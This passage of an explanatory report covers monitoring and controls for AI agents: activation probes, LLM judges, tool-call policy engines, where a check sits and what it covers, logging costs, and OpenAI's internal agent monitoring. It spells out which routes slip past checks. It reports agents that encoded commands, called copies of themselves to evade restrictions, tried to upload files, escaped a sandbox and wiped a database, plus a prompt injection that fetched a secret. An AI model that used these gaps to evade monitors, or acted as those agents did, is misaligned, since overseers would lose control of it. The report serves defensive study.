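Much of this work treats a prompt or an exchange as one unit. An agent's session can run for hundreds of steps, most of them harmless, so a system must locate the harm within the session to interrupt at the right moment. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this at Reflection AI, the developer of a model called Beam. The probe gives a score at every token and keeps a running memory of the session. To train it, a language model divided about 52,000 sessions into short passages, each containing one request, action or explanation,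 and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. These labels allowed the probe to learn where in a session harm occurred, as well as whether it occurred.

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large model acting as judge under the same limit, caught 72.7 per cent. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8 per cent against 7.2 per cent. At judging only whether a session contained any harm, the probe and the judge were almost level, at 94.1 and 92.6 per cent. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same method labelled both its training data and the test data, while the judge had only a general policy and one attempt at each passage.

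The judges recognised harmful requests much better than harmful help. Kimi K3 caught 85 per cent of the harmful requests but only 67 per cent of the harmful passages written by the agent, and two smaller judges did worse on the agent's passages. The probe caught 95 per cent of the requests and 92 per cent of the passages. It had no such lead on single requests outside a long session. In a separate test of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the probe caught 79 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent.

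An alert can also be correct but late. In 1,865 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe first raised an alert before or during the first harmful passage. In 795 it raised one only afterwards, and in 168 it never raised one. A late alert can still prevent the next step, but the agent may already have given some harmful help.

Alfano and colleagues also measured delay in a system that held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8 per cent. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase few people would notice. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss to 0.6 per cent, the figure in the paper's summary. But that setup used five processors instead of the unmonitored model's four, so output per processor fell by about a fifth.

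### Harms and traffic outside the tests

All the main results come from laboratories testing their own checks, and they concern weapons or cyberattacks. They include no detection rate for refund fraud or leaks of customers' addresses. A provider's checks could therefore perform as published and still miss all ten of the retailer's seriously harmful sessions. Alfano and colleagues say that extending their probe to biological weapons would require new training data, a clear policy and new tests. A judge is easier to redirect because the retailer could give it a policy on refunds in an afternoon, but the retailer would have to test it on labelled examples to know how well it worked.

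A check's performance also varies with the traffic, even for the harm it was trained on. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92 per cent of harmful sessions generated by an automated attacker, but only 73 per cent of those in data from deployed systems. False alarms can also be rarer than the setting allows. At the 5 per cent setting, the probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from an outside collection. An organisation therefore has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

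Deliberately disguised requests are even harder to catch. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the best judge missed 21 per cent of one set of such requests, and the probe they selected missed 42 per cent. They say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The tests may be too easy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that results on any benchmark probably overestimate real safety, because no list of harms is complete and real attackers can invent methods the test doesn't include. It adds that misuse is much rarer in real use than in benchmarks. About 45 per cent of the sessions in Alfano and colleagues' main test contained harm, compared with the retailer's one in 100,000, so a much larger share of the retailer's alerts would be false.

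Another reason for caution is that Alfano and colleagues left a passage out of both training and scoring when their labelling process could not settle whether it was harmful. A probe or a judge would be most likely to go wrong on such passages, and a deployed system still has to decide whether to let them through.

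## What do checks on tool calls catch and miss?

A tool call is easier to check than a paragraph of text because it consists of a tool's name and a few labelled fields. A rule can determine whether a refund is for $100 or less, whereas a content check can only estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. But a call that wrongly passes the check takes effect at once, and the check may receive very little of the context that led to the call.

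### The path of one refund

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has signed in and asked for a refund. The model proposes a call to the refund tool with three arguments: the customer's number, the order number and the amount, $40. Before any money moves, the harness sends the call to a gateway, where a program called a policy engine checks it against written rules and decides whether to allow it.

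AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway of this kind, also using the example of an online retailer's customer-service agent. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Cedar is the language its customers use to write the rules. The caller's identity comes from a token created when the shopper signed in, and the model can't alter it. But the model writes the tool call's arguments, so they may be mistaken or the result of a prompt injection. A good rule therefore compares the arguments with the token or with fixed limits.

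This works only if the identity is the customer's. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a gateway that accepts customers' sign-in tokens can pass on details such as a username or role for rules to check. If the agent instead calls the gateway under a single machine identity belonging to the retailer, a rule can test only that identity, which is the same in all of the million daily sessions.

In a simplified form of Cedar, the retailer's rule might look like this:

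```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
)
when {
  context.input.customer_id == principal.id &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The rule permits a refund if the customer number in the call matches the sign-in and the amount is no more than $100. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, the engine denies any call that no rule permits, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". The kettle refund passes, so the gateway forwards the call and the payment system pays. The log record might be:

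```
time       2026-12-05 14:02:11
trace      session 20817, step 4
caller     customer 88213, from sign-in token
tool       issue_refund
arguments  customer 88213, order 4471, amount 40
rule       own-account-refund-100
mode       enforcing
decision   allow
response   paid, reference R-5512
```

Unlike a default log, this record includes the order and the amount. It also keeps the gateway's decision separate from the payment system's response, because the payment system can reject a refund that the gateway allowed.

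The rule would stop a $4,000 refund or a refund to another customer's account, but it would miss a fraudster who signs in under their own name and persuades the agent to refund someone else's order, because the customer number would match and the amount could be small. AWS's rules can refer only to the caller, the gateway, the tool and the call's own input, so they can't look up who placed order 4471. The refund tool has to check that before it pays.

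The engine also checks each call separately. Cedar has no loops or stored state, which keeps decisions quick and predictable. However, ten refunds of $90 would each pass a $100 limit. A daily limit needs a component that keeps count, such as the payment system. Rules of this kind also can't establish whether the kettle arrived broken.

### Mistakes in the rules

A policy engine enforces a rule as written, even when the rule is wrong. One sample rule in AWS's documentation is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but it tests for amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

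AWS offers a mathematical analysis that finds some errors before a rule takes effect. In one of its examples, a "permit" rule allows certain customers refunds under $100, but a "forbid" rule blocks their refunds under $500, so together they allow none. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example, adding a condition to an exception seems to make the rule stricter, but the new version allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the author intended that.

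A trial on real traffic can reveal more. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates a rule without enforcing it and counts the requests where the rule would have changed the decision. If the $100 limit would have blocked 300 of the retailer's 20,000 daily refunds, staff could read those 300 before enforcing the limit.

There are two such settings, one for each rule and one for the whole engine, and the engine's takes precedence. If somebody leaves the engine in log-only mode, even a rule marked active blocks nothing. The mistake may be hard to spot in ordinary logs. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* compared records from December 2025 and found that, in log-only mode, calls the policy would have allowed looked the same as calls it would have denied. When the engine was enforcing, the record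 of a denied call contained an error and the reason, which was that no policy had applied. AWS's current documentation directs users to traces and metrics for log-only results.

### Checking the tool response

The refund tool returns only a payment reference, but the kettle maker's recall notice could contain a prompt injection. Microsoft scans tool responses for prompt injections. Anthropic uses a probe in its coding agent, Claude Code, to scan files, web pages and other tool output before they reach the model. If the probe flags something, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The work can continue after a false alarm, but protection against a real injection depends on the model following the warning.

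API7's documentation for its gateway says that a block on the arguments stops a call before it reaches the tool, while a block on the result only withholds what the tool returned after running. In both cases the agent receives a failed result. Blocking the result is fine if the tool only fetched a web page. But if the tool issued a refund, the money has already moved, and the agent may try again because it received a failure message. The retailer would then pay twice unless its refund tool rejected duplicates.

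### How much of the conversation a check receives

A $40 refund on the customer's own order satisfies the retailer's rule even if the customer only asked where the parcel was. A check can catch that mistake only if it covers the conversation as well as the call.

AWS's gateway rules don't receive the earlier messages in a conversation. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) announced that customers could add content checks to these rules. These checks let a rule examine a tool's output as well, but still not the earlier messages.

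Bedrock Agents, another AWS product, runs the agent's whole loop for the customer. A developer can add a check around a tool call in the function that carries out the call. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, an article for the monitoring company Datadog, says that this function receives only the current call's parameters and not what the user originally asked. AWS's *Configure Lambda functions to send information that an Amazon Bedrock agent elicits* also lists the user's message for the current turn, a session identifier and any facts that the developer has stored for the session. The function doesn't receive earlier messages or the results of earlier calls.

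The user's latest message may add little. If the kettle customer's last message was "Yes, please go ahead", the function receives those words with an order number and an amount, which don't show what the customer agreed to. The developer could partly fix this by storing the order number the customer gave at the start.

Matsuzaki ran the same attack on a managed agent and on one whose loop the developer had built. A user asked for a summary of a software issue whose text contained an instruction to fetch a dummy secret with a second tool. In the managed version, the check detected the secret only after the tool had returned it. In the developer-built version, Datadog's product checked the conversation so far at each step. It marked the user's request and the first tool call as safe, then flagged the issue's text, the call for the secret, the secret itself and the final answer.

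Matsuzaki had switched blocking off to follow the attack to its end. With blocking on, both versions could have kept the secret out of the reply, but only the second could have stopped the call that fetched it. That difference would matter much more for a tool that pays refunds. The demonstration illustrates what each check receives, but it covers only one attack and so provides no detection rate. Datadog also sells the product that did better.

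Policy engines can also use history. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and earlier actions in the session. The retailer could write a rule that refuses any refund after the agent has read an outside web page, but that would also block the legitimate kettle refund, because the agent read the recall notice first. The engine can send such a call to a language model or a person instead of refusing it. The paper doesn't test how many harmful calls the engine catches.

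In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier that uses a language model judges each action before it runs. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports Anthropic's published results. The classifier wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real internal requests. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17 per cent of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted. The last figure comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

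If the 0.4 per cent rate held for the retailer, a check on its 20,000 daily refunds would wrongly stop about 80. A check on every tool call, at three calls a session, would wrongly stop about 12,000 calls a day. The retailer's rate could differ, since the 0.4 per cent figure comes from a coding agent.

The usual alternative is to ask a person to approve each action. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), Anthropic planted dangerous commands in the work of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of them at the approval prompt, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic cited the study when it made auto mode the default. People protecting their own files may also be more careful than paid testers. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any permission step that depends on a person approving one routine action after another.

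### Four places for the check

A check on tool calls can run in four main places. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. The harness may have a permission step, which allows an action, refuses it or asks the user. A policy engine can run inside the agent's process and test each call the harness passes to it. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files, networks and other programs, can record or block what the agent's process does.

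*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how much a check covers at each position. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the network or starting another program, and compares eight designs, from no check at all to a check in the kernel. A route counts as checked if it crosses a point where the control can evaluate the action.

| Position | What a check there can inspect | Routes checked, out of 15 |
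|---|---|---|
| Simple gateway | Tool name, arguments and headers of requests sent through it | 1 |
| Harness permission step | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Policy engine in the process | Argument values, and whatever else the harness supplies | 5 |
| Operating system's kernel | Files opened, network addresses and programs started | 13 |

The gateway checks three routes if the organisation also sends calls to tools on the agent's own machine through it. The organisation can also block the agent's other outgoing connections, which closes one more route, but no policy evaluates the blocked attempts.

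agentgateway (2026), an open-source gateway project, lists eight points in an agent's run where a check could act. Its product covers four: before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. Checks at the other four (startup, user input, final output and shutdown) need code in the agent. So the same gateway can cover half the points in a run but only one of the 15 routes.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, five routes bypass every design except the kernel check. They include file operations that a tool's own code performs directly, and background programs that keep running after the call that started them ends. For one of the five, even a kernel check works only in some set-ups. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission step provides more detail about each call but catches none of the five. A kernel check complements the harness check better, because together they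 would cover 14 routes, and the fifteenth in some set-ups.

Monitoring at the kernel covers more activity but gives much less information about each action. When the retailer's agent pays the kettle refund, a kernel record might contain the name of a process, the address of the payment system and the time. It would not contain the customer, the order, the amount, the tool's name or the session, so the retailer could not enforce its $100 limit at the kernel. The kernel also records the activity of every other program on the machine, and staff have to separate that from the agent's activity.

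The policy engine's limit depends more on how developers build it. Toyoda and colleagues' comparison restricts it to argument values, but Luo and colleagues' engine also receives the identity, the tool and the session history from a small piece of code that runs beside the agent. Whoever runs the model can also check before it makes a call. Tatsat and Shater (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026) read a model's activations just before each action to estimate how risky the action will be.

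The number of routes doesn't measure risk either, because several of the 15 exist only if the agent can run commands or start programs, as a coding agent can. The retailer's agent has four kinds of tool and runs no commands. If it can reach all four only through the gateway, a check there could cover nearly everything the agent does. But if the order lookup runs as a function inside the harness, the gateway never receives that call.

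An organisation can test whether its tool calls pass through a gateway. Microsoft recommends that users of its own gateway confirm that each tool's address points to the gateway, not directly to the tool's server, and then check that requests appear in the gateway's metrics when the agent uses the tool.

### Testing coverage

Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products, using 15 actions that are different from the 15 routes. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. They replayed the same fixed actions in every run, with no model choosing what to do. Before each run, they confirmed that the control would refuse an action it was supposed to refuse. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened, and they compared its record with the control's own log.

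For the gateway, the researchers used a module from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Together, the module and the harness's permission step checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. For the kernel, the researchers used ActPlane, the only product they found that enforces rules there. It checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed the tool calls, which pass through the kernel as ordinary data traffic, because it didn't intercept that traffic.

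Each set-up checked 7 of the 15 actions, with no overlap. A buyer who compared only the totals would think them equal, even though one would cover every refund call and the other none. If both ran together and behaved as they did separately, they would miss one action. ActPlane also covered far less than a monitor in the kernel could. It was also hard to run, loading on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

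The test's 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the other 11 are based on reasoning about the designs. The simple gateway's results were the same with two different harnesses, which suggests that they depend more on the gateway's position than on the particular agent.

"Checked" also means only that the action passed through a point where the control could make a decision about it. A control that approved every fraudulent refund would still have full coverage of refund calls. Toyoda and colleagues leave the accuracy of the decisions to future work.

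### Before every call, or once at the end

An agent may have to wait for each check to finish. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, each check by Datadog's product added between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. One turn with only two tool calls had six checks, which together added more than ten seconds.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeating that delay by checking once, just before the agent's final reply. AgentDoG 1.5 is a family of small models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained to judge an agent's whole run. While the agent works, a separate program records its tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning. When the reply is ready, the program holds it until the model has judged the run, and blocks it if the verdict is "unsafe".

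Liu and colleagues give two reasons for placing the check just before the agent's reply. Long tasks can involve dozens or even hundreds of tool calls, so checking after each one would make the agent noticeably slower. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let developers insert checks, but the common ones all allow one before the reply. A check at the end also covers all the steps together. For example, an order lookup for one customer and an email to another may each look normal but together suggest a leak.

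The delay depends a lot on the check. In these tests, the larger AgentDoG model, with 4 billion parameters, began its output in about 0.3 seconds or less, but generated an analysis of roughly 380 to 490 tokens with each verdict. At its measured speed, that takes 8 to 10 seconds, so running it at each of 20 tool calls would add about three minutes. Llama Guard 3, an older safety classifier, generated only three or four tokens and took about a tenth of a second per call, or about two seconds over 20 calls. Delay is therefore a weak reason to leave calls unchecked, though it is a good reason not to run a slow judge at every call.

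Liu and colleagues tested the final check on an agent called OpenClaw. The table shows in how many cases an unsafe reply still reached the user.

| Test set | No check | AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety: harmful financial actions | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard: leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench: private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

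AgentDoG did clearly better than Llama Guard on AgentHazard, where Llama Guard stopped nothing, but it still let about two-thirds of the leaks through. The two performed about equally on the small sets. Liu and colleagues measured unsafe replies and delay in this test but not false alarms, so it's unclear how many harmless replies the check would withhold.

The test was also limited to harms that withholding the reply could prevent. It included only 35 cases from CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks did their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. It is less clear whether the ClawSafety cases fit this limit. They count as unsafe if the final reply indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. If the agent really had paid the wrong person, blocking the reply would improve the score without recovering the money.

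A check that runs before the agent replies can prevent harm from the reply itself. If the retailer's agent is about to tell a stranger where a customer lives, the check can stop the disclosure. If the agent has already emailed the address, the check is too late to stop that, and withholding the reply might make matters worse, because a reply that mentioned the email could have alerted an honest customer to the mistake.

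Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't undo earlier actions. They recommend combining it with checks on selected tool calls, rules that account for permissions, and human approval for high-risk actions. The retailer could run its $100 rule before each refund with almost no delay, and run the slower judge once, before the reply. If the judge flagged a refund already paid, staff could still try to recover the money.

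## Can an organisation log every interaction, and at what cost?

The invented retailer could store every interaction that passes through its own systems for between $10 and $100 a day. Checking them all automatically would cost thousands of dollars a day, and having people skim them all would cost about $1 million a day. Some AI use never passes through the retailer's systems, so the retailer couldn't log it at any price.

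### One day's traffic

In English, a token averages about four characters, and each character takes one byte to store. The retailer's 10 billion tokens a day therefore come to about 40 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The retailer can keep this text in plain storage, which only holds the files, or in a searchable log service. The log service indexes the text as it arrives, so staff can search for an order number and within seconds find every session that mentions it.

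We assume that plain storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and that the log service charges 50 cents per gigabyte to load the text and 3 cents per gigabyte a month to keep it. These round figures are close to what large cloud companies have charged in recent years. We also assume that an automatic check costs between 10 cents and $1 per million tokens, depending on the model, and that a reviewer costs $30 an hour.

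| What the retailer does with one day's traffic | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in plain storage for a year | 40 GB | $10 |
| Keeps it in a searchable log for a year | 40 GB | $34 |
| Checks all of it automatically, once | 10 billion tokens | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Has people skim every session for two minutes | 33,000 hours | $1 million |

If the retailer did this every day, the searchable log would cost about $12,600 a year and the automatic checks would cost between $365,000 and $3.65 million. The log service costs more than three times as much as plain storage, but the difference is $24 a day, which is less than an hour of one reviewer's time costs.

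Logging can cost more than this. The 40 gigabytes include only text, and customers may well send photos, for example of a broken kettle. If one session in twenty included a 2-megabyte photo, the photos would take up 100 gigabytes a day, more than twice as much as the text. Some log services also charge for each search based on how much text it covers. At an assumed half a cent per gigabyte, one search through a full year of the retailer's text would cost $73, so ten such searches a day would cost far more than storage.

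The retailer could avoid much of that by indexing only the metadata and keeping the text in plain storage, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive content. If each session produces 20 records with half a kilobyte of metadata each, the metadata comes to 10 gigabytes a day, and this split would cost about $18 for each day's traffic instead of $34. The saving hardly matters at this scale, but the split would also let staff search the metadata without having access to what customers wrote, which is a better reason for it.

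The estimate for automatic checks only covers a model reading each session once. A judge also needs a written policy to apply. Sending a 2,000-token policy with every session adds 2 billion tokens a day, or a fifth of the bill. A judge that explains its verdicts costs even more, because providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Checks that use fixed rules or probes cost far less.

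### Readers

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each session and reads for seven and a half hours a day can review 225 sessions. The retailer would need about 4,400 reviewers at work every day, which means employing about 6,200 if each works a five-day week.

Even that would only be enough for skimming. A session of 10,000 tokens contains about 7,500 words, which take half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Reading every session in full would take about 67,000 reviewers a day. Reviewers could skip the standard instructions and the menus of web pages, but they would then miss things like an instruction hidden in a web page.

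Reviewers mostly read sessions that an automatic check has flagged, so the number of reviewers the retailer needs depends largely on the check's false positive rate. At 1 per cent, the check would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions a day, and skimming them would take 44 reviewers and cost $10,000, as much as the most expensive automatic check. At 0.1 per cent, skimming would take four or five reviewers and cost $1,000. The retailer could therefore spend $5,000 a day more on a check with the lower rate and still save $4,000 a day. The saving would be much larger if reviewers read flagged sessions properly, as they probably should.

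Staff time is also harder to expand than storage. The retailer can send a cloud company twice as much text tomorrow without notice, but it can't hire and train twice as many reviewers by then. Flagged sessions may double on the day a new kind of fraud spreads, with no extra reviewers to read them.

### Why agents' logs grow so fast

The 40-gigabyte figure also holds only if the retailer stores each piece of text once. Because the harness resends the conversation with every model call, saving every prompt in full would triple the retailer's text to 120 gigabytes a day. Keeping one day's traffic searchable for a year would then cost about $103.

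Longer tasks make the repetition much worse. If a task has *n* steps and each adds *d* new tokens, the first prompt contains *d* tokens, the second 2*d*, and the last *nd*. The total is

*d* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, the log holds 2,000 × 1,275, or 2.55 million, tokens, but only 100,000 of them are distinct. For *n* steps, the log is (*n* + 1) / 2 times as large as the distinct text, so the ratio rises with the number of steps.

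| Steps, at 2,000 new tokens each | Distinct tokens | Tokens logged if each prompt is saved whole | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | 25.5 |
| 300 | 600,000 | 90.3 million | 150.5 |

This is enough to make storage expensive. If each of the retailer's million daily sessions ran to 50 steps, logging whole prompts would fill 10,200 gigabytes a day. Keeping one day's prompts in the searchable log for a year would cost about $8,800, compared with $344 for storing only the distinct text.

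The log grows more slowly if the harness limits the length of the prompt. Once the harness starts replacing old messages with a summary, as Codex does, the prompts stop getting longer and each further step adds roughly the same amount to the log.

An organisation can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once, under its own identifier, and recording each model call's prompt as an ordered list of those identifiers. In the 50-step task, the messages take up about 400 kilobytes. The lists contain 1,275 identifiers in total, which add about 41 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. Saving every prompt whole would take 10.2 megabytes, about 23 times as much as the messages and lists combined.

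This method requires more care than saving everything. When the harness summarises or edits the history, the log must record the new text as a new message, or an investigator will reconstruct a prompt that the model never received. Losing one early message also leaves a gap in every later prompt that included it. Messages that many sessions share need a separate identifier for each version. If the retailer stores its refund policy once and later overwrites it, the records of a million old sessions will appear to contain a policy that didn't exist at the time.

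Storing text once doesn't reduce the cost of checking, because a judge may still have to read the history to assess the latest step. For the 50-step task, a judge costs between 1 and 10 cents if it reads the distinct text once, and between 26 cents and $2.55 if it rereads the whole history at every step. For a million such tasks a day, rereading would cost at least $255,000 a day. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the cost, and a check that keeps a running memory of the session, like Alfano and colleagues' probe, avoids the rereading.

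### What practitioners told NIST

Several participants in the NIST workshops named the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" as a barrier, and some singled out lengthy agentic tasks. They also mentioned the extra cost when a person has to be involved. Rao and colleagues give no amounts, so their report can't be used to check the retailer's figures. But the complaints are consistent with the arithmetic, in which long tasks and human readers make monitoring expensive.

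Some organisations may choose not to monitor because of the cost. One participant thought that monitoring would have to become cheap enough to be practical, or companies would have to accept paying more. Another said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already want it. This is a problem for firms that sell AI systems, because they bear the cost of monitoring while much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

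Developers may also have to accept a "monitorability tax", according to a prediction by Baker and colleagues that Rao and colleagues cite. For example, a developer might deploy a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, because its behaviour is easier to monitor.

Monitoring also has costs beyond storage and computing. Participants said that qualified experts are hard to hire and existing staff hard to train. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have blind spots and be overconfident. Another said that measures are calculated differently for each use of AI, which prevents the organisation from building one monitoring platform for all of them. A retailer with a customer-service agent, a stock-ordering agent and a fraud detector may therefore have to do much of the work three times. It also has to decide in advance how staff should respond to an alert,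 which participants said was often unclear.

**Scattered logs.** An organisation may record everything and still be unable to connect the records. Participants said it was difficult to log across distributed infrastructure, where parts of a system run on different machines. In the kettle example, the harness records the conversation, the gateway records the refund decision, the payment system records the payment, and an outside supplier records the confirmation email. A simple search can connect these records if all four include the same session number.

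Without a shared number, staff have to match records by time and content. The retailer pays about one refund every four seconds. If the payment system's clock could be ten seconds fast or slow, each payment could match four or five refunds by time alone. The order number would usually identify the right one. Records of the agent fetching a web page are harder to match, because they have no order number and the retailer has more than ten new sessions every second.

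Systems with several agents are also harder to log because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant, as Biswas points out in work cited by Rao and colleagues. Suppose a stock agent reports that a kettle is available while a sales agent is selling the last one. Each log may be accurate, but an investigator who combines them could get the order of events wrong.

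### AI use that never reaches the log

The costs so far all concern interactions that the retailer knows about. NIST's participants also described AI use that their organisations couldn't see, some of it in applications that other companies run. One participant said of these suppliers, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

The retailer may not have decided to use AI in such cases. Its accounting supplier could add an assistant to software that the finance team has used for years. Participants said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before staff began using them. The retailer could ask the supplier for logs, but it would get only what the supplier records and agrees to share.

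Staff also use AI services through personal accounts, even when their employer provides an approved tool. An employee might paste a spreadsheet of customers' complaints into a chatbot on a personal phone and ask for a summary. The spreadsheet leaves the company, but neither the prompt nor the response passes through a harness or gateway that the retailer runs. On a company laptop, network records might show that somebody visited the chatbot's website, when they did so and how much data they sent, but a phone using its own mobile connection would leave no record with the retailer.

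Employers will find it hard to measure how often employees use AI through personal accounts, because they have no complete list of interactions to count. The Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown agents at 82 per cent of enterprises, but those agents were in the companies' own systems, where a search could find them. Personal accounts leave less to find, and employees may not admit in a survey to breaking a company rule.

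This also makes claims of full coverage hard to interpret. Suppose the retailer captures all of its million daily sessions, but its staff hold another 5,000 conversations a day with outside chatbots. The retailer could report 100 per cent coverage, although the true figure would be 99.5 per cent. Even that figure could mislead, because the missing conversations might include the payroll file, while most of the captured sessions are about late parcels.

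Other people's agents raise a similar problem. A customer may send an agent to ask the retailer for a refund. The retailer would capture the conversation but might not know that it was with a machine. Rao and colleagues note that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature, and that users can easily remove watermarks from AI-written text.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

The best evidence that near-complete monitoring is possible comes from OpenAI. In March 2026 the company announced that it was monitoring 99.9 per cent of the traffic from its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the agent's developers or users intend. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More severe cases went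 to a person within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitor checked almost all of this traffic, and people reviewed only the cases it escalated. The unchecked remainder, less than 0.1 per cent, came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, where an employee runs an agent outside the standard tools. This remainder is not a random sample of the traffic. Employees who build their own set-ups may give agents unusual permissions or remove limits that got in the way. At the retailer, 0.1 per cent would be 1,000 sessions a day, which could include all ten seriously harmful ones if those also came from unusual set-ups.

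The monitor found agents that had disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. After receiving hundreds of automated requests for the time, one agent began replying with instructions to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection, though some readers disagreed. The company said it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

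As evidence that the monitor worked, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with further cases. Critics rightly replied that this was a weak test. Employees tend to notice an agent that breaks something or behaves oddly on their screen, but an agent that hid its actions well could escape both them and the monitor, and the comparison would not reveal the miss. A stronger test would plant attacks designed to evade the monitor and count how many it caught. An OpenAI researcher answered that the models' reasoning currently seemed easy to monitor, so the monitor should detect a model planning such an attack. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

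Another objection was that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor agents built on the same model, and that the monitor might share the agents' faults or deliberately not report them. OpenAI accepted the concern and said that several monitors, including older models, examined each run.

### Wider coverage since August

The 99.9 per cent figure applied only to OpenAI's internal coding agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, explained that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of the company's most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

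In July, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI didn't say in its August post whether its monitoring had covered that test. After the incident, the company made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model, used tools for any purpose.

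In the new system, probes score every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the highest-priority alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the agent could keep working for an hour. That may be soon enough to limit a long intrusion, but the coding agent that wiped a company's database in April took nine seconds.

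OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers, though it says the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Anthropic's two-stage check for weapons questions would add far less, about 1 per cent, but it does a different job. It determines whether to stop a single exchange, whereas OpenAI's system examines long runs for several kinds of misbehaviour, including data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

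The 20 per cent figure also provides a rough check on the retailer's estimate. Counting resent history, the retailer's model processes about 30 billion tokens a day. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that costs $30,000 a day. Twenty per cent of that is $6,000, which is within the estimated range of $1,000 to $10,000 for automatic checks. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for its monitoring, but a retailer that set up its own checks would have to pay for them.

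By October, OpenAI had adopted better tests of its monitors than checking whether they agreed with employees. It now tries them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people attack the system to find weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found gaps in the system as it stood on and before 21 July.

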